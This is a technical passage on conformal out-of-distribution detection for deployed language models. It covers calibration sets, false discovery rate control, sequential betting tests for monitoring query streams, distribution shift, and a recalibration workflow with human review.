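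Smaller calibration sets also lowered the AUROC for MentaLLaMA on COVID-QA. For a single layer, a smaller set can change AUROC only through ties. For a merged p-value, it can also add enough noise to each layer's p-value to change which of two inputs has the lower average.

The extra answers, up to 18 per question, don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel. Each takes about 7 GB of graphics memory at reduced precision. But running them all at once means the method can't skip the remaining answers as soon as the answer changes. The linear readout that Li and colleagues tested adds only 1.5% to the time of a single pass through the model, but it needs OOD examples for training.

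For MentaLLaMA, reading three layers instead of layer 7 alone roughly triples the extra work and raises AUROC by 0.02. For EYE-LLaMA, AUROC rises by 0.06 to 0.08, which makes the extra work easier to justify if more out-of-distribution inputs are also detected at a low false alarm rate.

### A fairer comparison

The following procedure would compare the four detectors on equal terms:

1. Score every input once at every layer, and give all four detectors the same stored scores. Decide beforehand how to treat answers that never change, for example by giving them the lowest score.
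2. Check that each layer's raw score and p-value have the same AUROC, apart from the effect of ties. A larger difference points to an error.
3. On held-out in-distribution inputs, adjust each detector's cut-off until it flags 5% of them. Then measure the false alarm rate and power on fresh inputs. This shows which detector separates the inputs best.
4. Measure power again with each detector's guaranteed rule at ε = 0.05. The difference from step 3 is the power given up for the guarantee.
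5. Repeat the procedure over many calibration splits, using the same splits for every detector. Report the spread of each detector's power and of the differences between detectors.

A detector whose score takes only a few distinct values may be unable to flag exactly 5% of inputs in step 3, because many inputs can tie at the cut-off. Breaking these ties at random solves the problem for the comparison, even if the operator would not want random decisions in use.

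The spread in step 5 can be large. In one of Hennhöfer and Preisach's batch simulations, a score with an AUROC of 0.99 had an average power of 43%. Power varied across calibration sets of 1,000 inputs each, from about 10% at the 10th percentile to about 71% at the 90th. An operator has only one calibration set, so the power they get could be anywhere in that range.

Repeated splits still leave out some of the uncertainty. The standard deviation of 0.001 that Gupta and colleagues report reflects only the variation from re-splitting one fixed collection of legitimate questions, tested against fixed OOD datasets. Different questions from the same sources would give different results. With 2,019 COVID-19 questions and 2,000 eye questions, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.83 is about 0.006 by a standard formula. Resampling both sets of questions would include this uncertainty.

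Novello and colleagues define a conformal AUROC, which still summarizes the ranking in a single number. They plot the share of OOD inputs caught against the earlier upper bound on the false alarm rate, a bound that holds at every threshold at once, and take the area under the curve. With 1,000 in-distribution test inputs and δ = 0.1, the simple DKWM bound adds about 4 percentage points to every false alarm rate. An AUROC of 0.83 could then fall to about 0.79.

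The tighter bounds that Novello and colleagues prefer reduced measured performance less on their image benchmarks than on ADBench, a collection of anomaly detection datasets with mostly smaller test sets. The losses on ADBench also varied more from one dataset to another.

Conformal AUROC corrects only for chance in which in-distribution inputs were sampled, not for uncertainty in the measured share of OOD inputs caught. It also lowers different detectors' scores by similar amounts, so it rarely changes which one ranks first. Like ordinary AUROC, it can't show that a multiplier is wrong.

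The same bound is more useful at the single cut-off the operator will use, so a comparison should report it there, next to the detector's power.

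## Using a calibrated detector on live traffic

As OOD queries become rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. That share was 61% in the earlier example, where 5% of queries were OOD. Suppose instead that 1% of 10,000 queries are OOD. At ε = 0.05 and a power of 0.6, the detector flags 60 of the 100 OOD queries and 495 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so about 89% of its 555 alarms are false.

A lower ε improves that share but catches fewer OOD queries. The table uses the invented score from earlier, which averages two standard deviations higher for OOD inputs.

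| ε | Legitimate queries flagged | OOD queries flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 495 | 64 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 37 | 27% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 14 | 58% |

The right choice depends on what happens to flagged queries. Passing 495 legitimate queries to a larger model may cost little, but refusing to answer them would annoy the customers who sent them.

### Controlling the share of false alarms

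The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false alarms among all the flags in a batch, counted as zero when there are no flags. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps it below a target q:

1. Compute a conformal p-value for each of the m queries in the batch.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m.
4. Flag the k queries with the smallest p-values.

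With ten queries and q = 0.1, the first four limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.015, 0.034 and 0.038, and the rest are above 0.2, the procedure flags those four queries. It includes the third, whose p-value is over its limit, because the fourth p-value is under its limit.

Assume the p-values are independent, and let R be the number of flags. Each false alarm adds 1/R to the fraction of flags that are false alarms. For a legitimate query i, let Rᵢ be the number of flags the procedure would raise if pᵢ were zero. The procedure flags query i exactly when pᵢ ≤ qRᵢ/m, and in that case R = Rᵢ. Since Rᵢ depends only on the other p-values, the expected contribution of query i is at most (qRᵢ/m)/Rᵢ = q/m. Summing over the m₀ legitimate queries gives an FDR of at most qm₀/m.

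Conformal p-values that share a calibration set are dependent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new query tends to get a small p-value. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is of a positive form under which the bound qm₀/m still holds. They assume that scores have no ties and that legitimate queries are independent of one another and of the calibration data.

The FDR is an average, as *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) stresses, so the share of false alarms in one batch can be much higher. An unlucky calibration set can also raise that share in every batch. In a simulation by Hennhöfer and Preisach with 1,000 calibration inputs and a target of 10%, 31% of calibration sets gave an FDR above 10%. The Simes adjustment with δ = 0.1 nearly eliminated these cases, but average power fell from 56% to 0.1%. With 5,000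 calibration inputs, power fell only from 61% to 48%.

The procedure also can't be run until the whole batch is available. It therefore works for reviewing yesterday's log, but not for a gate that has to accept or reject each query as it arrives. Versions for sequential data exist, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that they are more conservative because they can't use future p-values.

### When the batch holds too few OOD queries

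The smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1), limits what the procedure can detect. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a batch of 1,000 and q = 0.1, the procedure can flag a query with that p-value only if it flags at least ten queries in total. If the batch contains five OOD queries, it can flag them only by also flagging at least five in-distribution queries. Hennhöfer and Preisach prove that no score can then have a power above 3.1%. With ten OOD queries, a perfect score allows the procedure to flag all of them.

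For the 10,000 queries above, a perfect score would need 999 calibration inputs. The invented score is imperfect, and even with unlimited calibration data it would catch only about 2% of the OOD queries at q = 0.1. If OOD inputs scored three standard deviations higher instead of two, it would catch about 36%.

Whether the procedure flags a query also depends on the rest of the batch. Using a score with an AUROC of 0.99, Hennhöfer and Preisach kept one OOD input and its p-value fixed and changed the other inputs in the batch. When it was the only OOD input, the procedure flagged it 75% of the time in a batch of 25 and 45% of the time in a batch of 250. Replacing nine of the legitimate inputs in the larger batch with OOD ones raised the 45% to 70%.

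They also tested three detectors on eight tabular datasets, with 2,000 calibration inputs and five anomalies in each batch of 100. Power was below 15% for 17 of the 24 detector-dataset pairs. Power had a rank correlation of 0.43 with AUROC and 0.92 with the share of anomalies that scored above 99.5% of normal inputs. Language model detectors may behave differently, but a builder who plans to control the FDR should measure that share directly.

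### Fisher's test fails across queries

Sometimes the operator wants to know whether a batch of m queries contains anything unusual, even if no single query stands out. One candidate is Fisher's method, which already failed for dependent layers. It sums −2 ln p over the queries and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom.

The shared calibration set breaks this comparison too. Bates and colleagues show that, for legitimate queries, the terms −2 ln p of any two queries have a correlation of 1/(n + 2). This seems negligible, but the number of pairs grows with the square of m, and the variance of the total ends up larger by a factor of about 1 + m/n. For large n, the error rate of a nominal 5% test approaches

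1 − Φ(1.645 / √(1 + m/n)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a nominal 5% error rate rises to 20.5% on average over calibration sets, and to at least 71.7% for the worst tenth of them. An operator who tests a day's 10,000 queries against 1,000 calibration inputs would get a false alarm on about 31% of ordinary days.

Bates and colleagues give a correction. If F is Fisher's total and γ = m/n, the operator compares

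(F + 2m(√(1 + γ) − 1)) / √(1 + γ)

with the usual chi-squared threshold. This restores the 5% rate for large samples, but again only on average over calibration sets.

### SCOPE's test for a continuing stream

SCOPE, the system by Li and colleagues that selects a layer on development data, also includes a test for traffic that never stops. It asks whether the detector is flagging more queries than its calibration predicts. The evidence E starts at 1, and after each query the test multiplies it by

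- p₁/b if the detector flagged the query,
- (1 − p₁)/(1 − b) if it did not.

Here b = ε + 1/(M + 1) is the baseline flag rate for M calibration inputs, and p₁ is a higher rate the operator picks in advance. The test raises an alarm about the stream when E reaches 1/α. The defaults are ε = 0.05, p₁ = 0.30 and α = 0.01. With a large calibration set, each flag multiplies E by about 6 and each unflagged query multiplies it by about 0.74. Three flags in a row at the start bring E to 216, above the alarm threshold of 100.

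E is like the wealth of a gambler who bets that the flag rate is above b. If the true rate equals b, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.737 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. In both cases, a gambler who stops on reaching 100 has an expected wealth of at most 1, so the probability of reaching 100 is at most 1/100. This result, called Ville's inequality, covers the whole stream, so the operator can check E after every query.

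Ordinary tests don't keep their stated false alarm rate when someone checks them repeatedly and acts on the first rejection. In a simulation in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), checking a 5% test ten times this way raised the false alarm rate to 21%. According to *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), someone who checks daily at the 5% level for a year will almost certainly see a false alarm.

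Li and colleagues tried the test on six kinds of stream. Each cell shows the share of queries flagged, followed by the share of streams in which E reached 100.

| Legitimate inputs | Stream | Linear readout | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Sentences from a translation dataset | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | Language-inference sentences | 40% / 85% | 0% / 0% |
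| Travel requests | Banking requests | 94% / 100% | 92% / 100% |
| 38 banking intents | 39 other banking intents | 4% / 1% | 18% / 76% |
| 38 banking intents | Reworded legitimate requests | 13% / 40% | 100% / 100% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews (null stream) | 6% / 2% | 5% / 1% |

The logarithm of E rises on average when the true flag rate r satisfies

r ln(p₁/b) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − b)) > 0.

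For b = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.30, this requires a flag rate above 14.6%. The Mahalanobis detector flagged only 18% of the unsupported banking intents, but the evidence still built up in most streams. With p₁ = 0.10, the required flag rate drops to about 7.2%.

Each stream in the table contains a single kind of input, but real traffic is mixed. If the detector has a power of 0.6, about 17% of traffic must be OOD before evidence tends to grow at the default settings, or about 4% with p₁ = 0.10. When 1% of queries are OOD, the flag rate is 5.55%, which is too low for evidence to tend to grow at either setting. SCOPE's test can therefore detect a surge of OOD traffic, but it will usually miss a small, steady share.

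The test is slow to detect a surge after a long quiet period, because the default bet lowers the logarithm of E by about 0.2 per query on legitimate traffic. If an OOD surge with a flag rate of 60% begins after 1,000 legitimate queries, the test takes about 215 more queries to raise an alarm, compared with about five if the surge comes first. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) addresses this weakness in a related test. The paper's version divides the gambler's initial stake among many possible start times and doesn't bet each part until its start time. The total is still a fair game, so Ville's inequality applies, and the delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period's length. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs, it detected changes two to five times faster than earlier tests.

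### An unlucky calibration set breaks the bet

The proof for SCOPE's test assumes that the detector's true rate of flagging legitimate queries is at most b. Calibration ensures this only on average over calibration sets, and the Beta distribution described earlier gives the chance that a particular calibration set produces a detector with a rate above b.

Suppose a threshold's false alarm rate averages 5% across calibration sets, with b = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.10. If the true rate for the calibration set being used is above 7.2%, E grows without limit on purely legitimate traffic, and a false alarm is eventually certain. The chance of drawing such a set is about 14% with 100 calibration inputs, 5% with 300 and 0.2% with 1,000. At a true rate of 7.5%, the alarm comes after roughly 2,300 queries.

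The default p₁ = 0.30 is less affected. At a true rate of 7.5%, the upper bound on the chance of ever reaching 100 is about 5%, still well above the promised 1%.

The null stream in Li and colleagues' table can't establish how often this happens. The shares of 2% and 1% are reassuringly low, but they come from five random splits with 20 shuffles each, and shuffling the same queries doesn't test a new calibration set.

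One remedy is to raise the baseline b. With 1,000 calibration inputs and the same threshold, the actual false alarm rate is below about 6.7% with probability 99%, so the operator can set b = 0.067. The total chance of a false alarm is then at most α + (1 − α)δ, where δ is the chance that the baseline is still too low. With α and δ both at 1%, this bound is about 2%. Liu, Prinster and Orabona obtain the same bound for their test, which bets on the p-values themselves. They subtract from each bet a penalty proportional to the bet's size and to the uncertainty left by the calibration set.

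Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the penalty by working out the exact distribution of each new query's rank given all the earlier ranks. For a detector that records only flags, their approach leads to a simple moving baseline. Suppose the detector flags a query when it outscores the ℓ-th largest of n calibration scores, and it has flagged k of the first t queries. If all of them are legitimate and there are no ties, the probability that it flags the next one is

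(ℓ + k) / (n + 1 + t).

With n = 999 and ℓ = 50, the baseline starts at 5%. If the detector flags 80 of the first 1,000 queries, the baseline rises to 130/2,000, or 6.5%, because the extra flags suggest an unlucky calibration set. Using this baseline in place of b makes SCOPE's bet exactly fair on average over calibration sets.

The moving baseline can also hide a real change, because over time it approaches the stream's own flag rate. Kuang and Xia prove that at a fixed calibration size, there is a limit on the power of any method that makes no assumptions about the score distribution, and that only more calibration data can raise this limit.

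### When legitimate traffic changes

All of these guarantees hold only if legitimate queries keep coming from the calibration distribution. A bank's customers ask more about tax in some months than in others, and a new group of users may write in a second language. Such shifts break exchangeability even though the operator wants to answer every query.

Text changes steadily over time. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) examined three collections of web text that span 2013 to as late as 2025, and found that topics and grammar moved further from their starting point almost every year. They also tested 19 language models on 12 dated datasets, and found that older test results were worse at predicting a model's next score. Customer queries may change faster or slower than web text, but the results are a reason to prefer recent calibration data to a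 larger, older collection.

A change in wording can badly affect a detector. When Li and colleagues tested 500 reworded banking requests at ε = 0.05, the Mahalanobis detector rejected all of them, a nearest-neighbour detector rejected 73%, and the linear readout rejected 13%. These results don't violate the calibration guarantee, which doesn't cover reworded requests. But if customers began drafting their messages with a writing assistant, an operator using the Mahalanobis detector might reject most of their messages.

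A test on the stream wouldn't show that the change was harmless. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) points out that tests that bet on conformal p-values do not, in general, separate harmful changes from benign ones. The operator also needs some information about the answers, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a method that tracks the model's average loss over time and raises an alarm when it becomes too high.

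If only the mix of legitimate queries has changed, the operator can reweight the old calibration set. Let w(x) be how much more common an input like x is among legitimate queries now than it was in the calibration data. The weighted p-value replaces counts with sums of weights:

p = (w(x) + sum of w over calibration inputs scoring at least as high) / (w(x) + sum of w over all calibration inputs).

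This is valid if the weights are correct, but no weighting can supply a kind of query that the calibration distribution never produces.

Estimating the weights is difficult with long activation vectors. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and derived weights from its output. For three of four safety classifiers, this added classifier separated old and new inputs perfectly, which pushed every weight to the same minimum. With equal weights, the method no longer adjusted for the change, and it gave no warning of the failure. Compressing the vectors to 32 numbers helped on the one type of change where Leong measured the result.

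Ignoring the change can be worse. In one of Hennhöfer and Preisach's experiments with a strong shift, the unweighted Benjamini-Hochberg procedure had a median FDR of about 25% at a target of 10%. Under a milder shift, however, using estimated weights reduced the procedure's median power from 9.9% to 5.2%. If an operator can label new queries, a fresh calibration set seems the better option.

### OOD queries in the calibration set

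A calibration set collected from live traffic will usually contain some OOD queries. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that this normally makes the detector flag too few queries. Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration inputs are OOD and outscore all the legitimate ones. At ε = 0.05, the false alarm rate drops to about 2.1%, and the power of the invented score falls from 64% to 48%. At ε = 0.03, no legitimate query is flagged, and an OOD query is flagged only if it outscores at least one of those 30.

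Contamination raises the false alarm rate only if the OOD inputs tend to score lower than legitimate ones. Bashari and colleagues consider this uncommon in practice, and on nine datasets they consistently found false alarm rates below the target.

Deleting the highest-scoring inputs from the calibration set can push the false alarm rate above its target, because some of those inputs are legitimate. If an operator removes the top 30 from a clean set of 1,000, the false alarm rate at ε = 0.05 rises to 7.8%. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label the highest-scoring inputs, perhaps 50 of them, and remove only those that are OOD. The guarantee is then approximate, but in their experiments the method recovered power while keeping the false alarm rate at or below its target.

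Recalibrating only on queries that the detector let through removes the top scores from the calibration set. At ε = 0.05, the first update leaves out the top 5% of legitimate scores, so the new threshold flags 9.8% of legitimate queries. After a second update, the detector flags 14.3%. A refreshed calibration set must therefore include legitimate queries that the old detector flagged.

### Monitoring and recalibrating

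An operator could combine these methods as follows:

1. Estimate the share of OOD traffic and choose ε from the number of false alarms that reviewers or customers can tolerate.
2. Store the scores of a random sample of all queries, whether or not the detector flagged them, and have people label part of it. With 300 legitimate queries, the estimated false alarm rate is accurate to about 2.5 percentage points either way.
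3. Run a sequential test on the flags, with a baseline that allows for an unlucky calibration set and bets that start at different times.
4. When the test raises an alarm, read a sample of recent flagged queries before changing anything. They may reveal a surge of unsupported requests, a new way of phrasing ordinary ones, or a technical fault.
5. If legitimate traffic has changed, draw a new calibration set from recent queries. Label the highest scorers and remove only confirmed OOD queries.
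6. Check on separate labelled queries that the score still catches OOD inputs, then set the new threshold and restart the sequential test.

Step 4 needs a person because the right response depends on the cause. Recalibrating on a surge of recipe requests would make a banking detector accept recipes. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software reports that the stream has changed and leaves retraining or recalibration to the user. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) adds that conformal monitors don't identify which groups of users a change affects, so the labelled sample should record the language, format and source of each query.

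The monitor also needs representative calibration data. Leong's monitor compared recent scores with stored ones, and its false alarm rate was 5.4 times higher on varied production traffic until Leong recalibrated it on similar traffic. The operator should recalibrate after any update to the language model, the prompt template or the judge, without waiting for an alarm.
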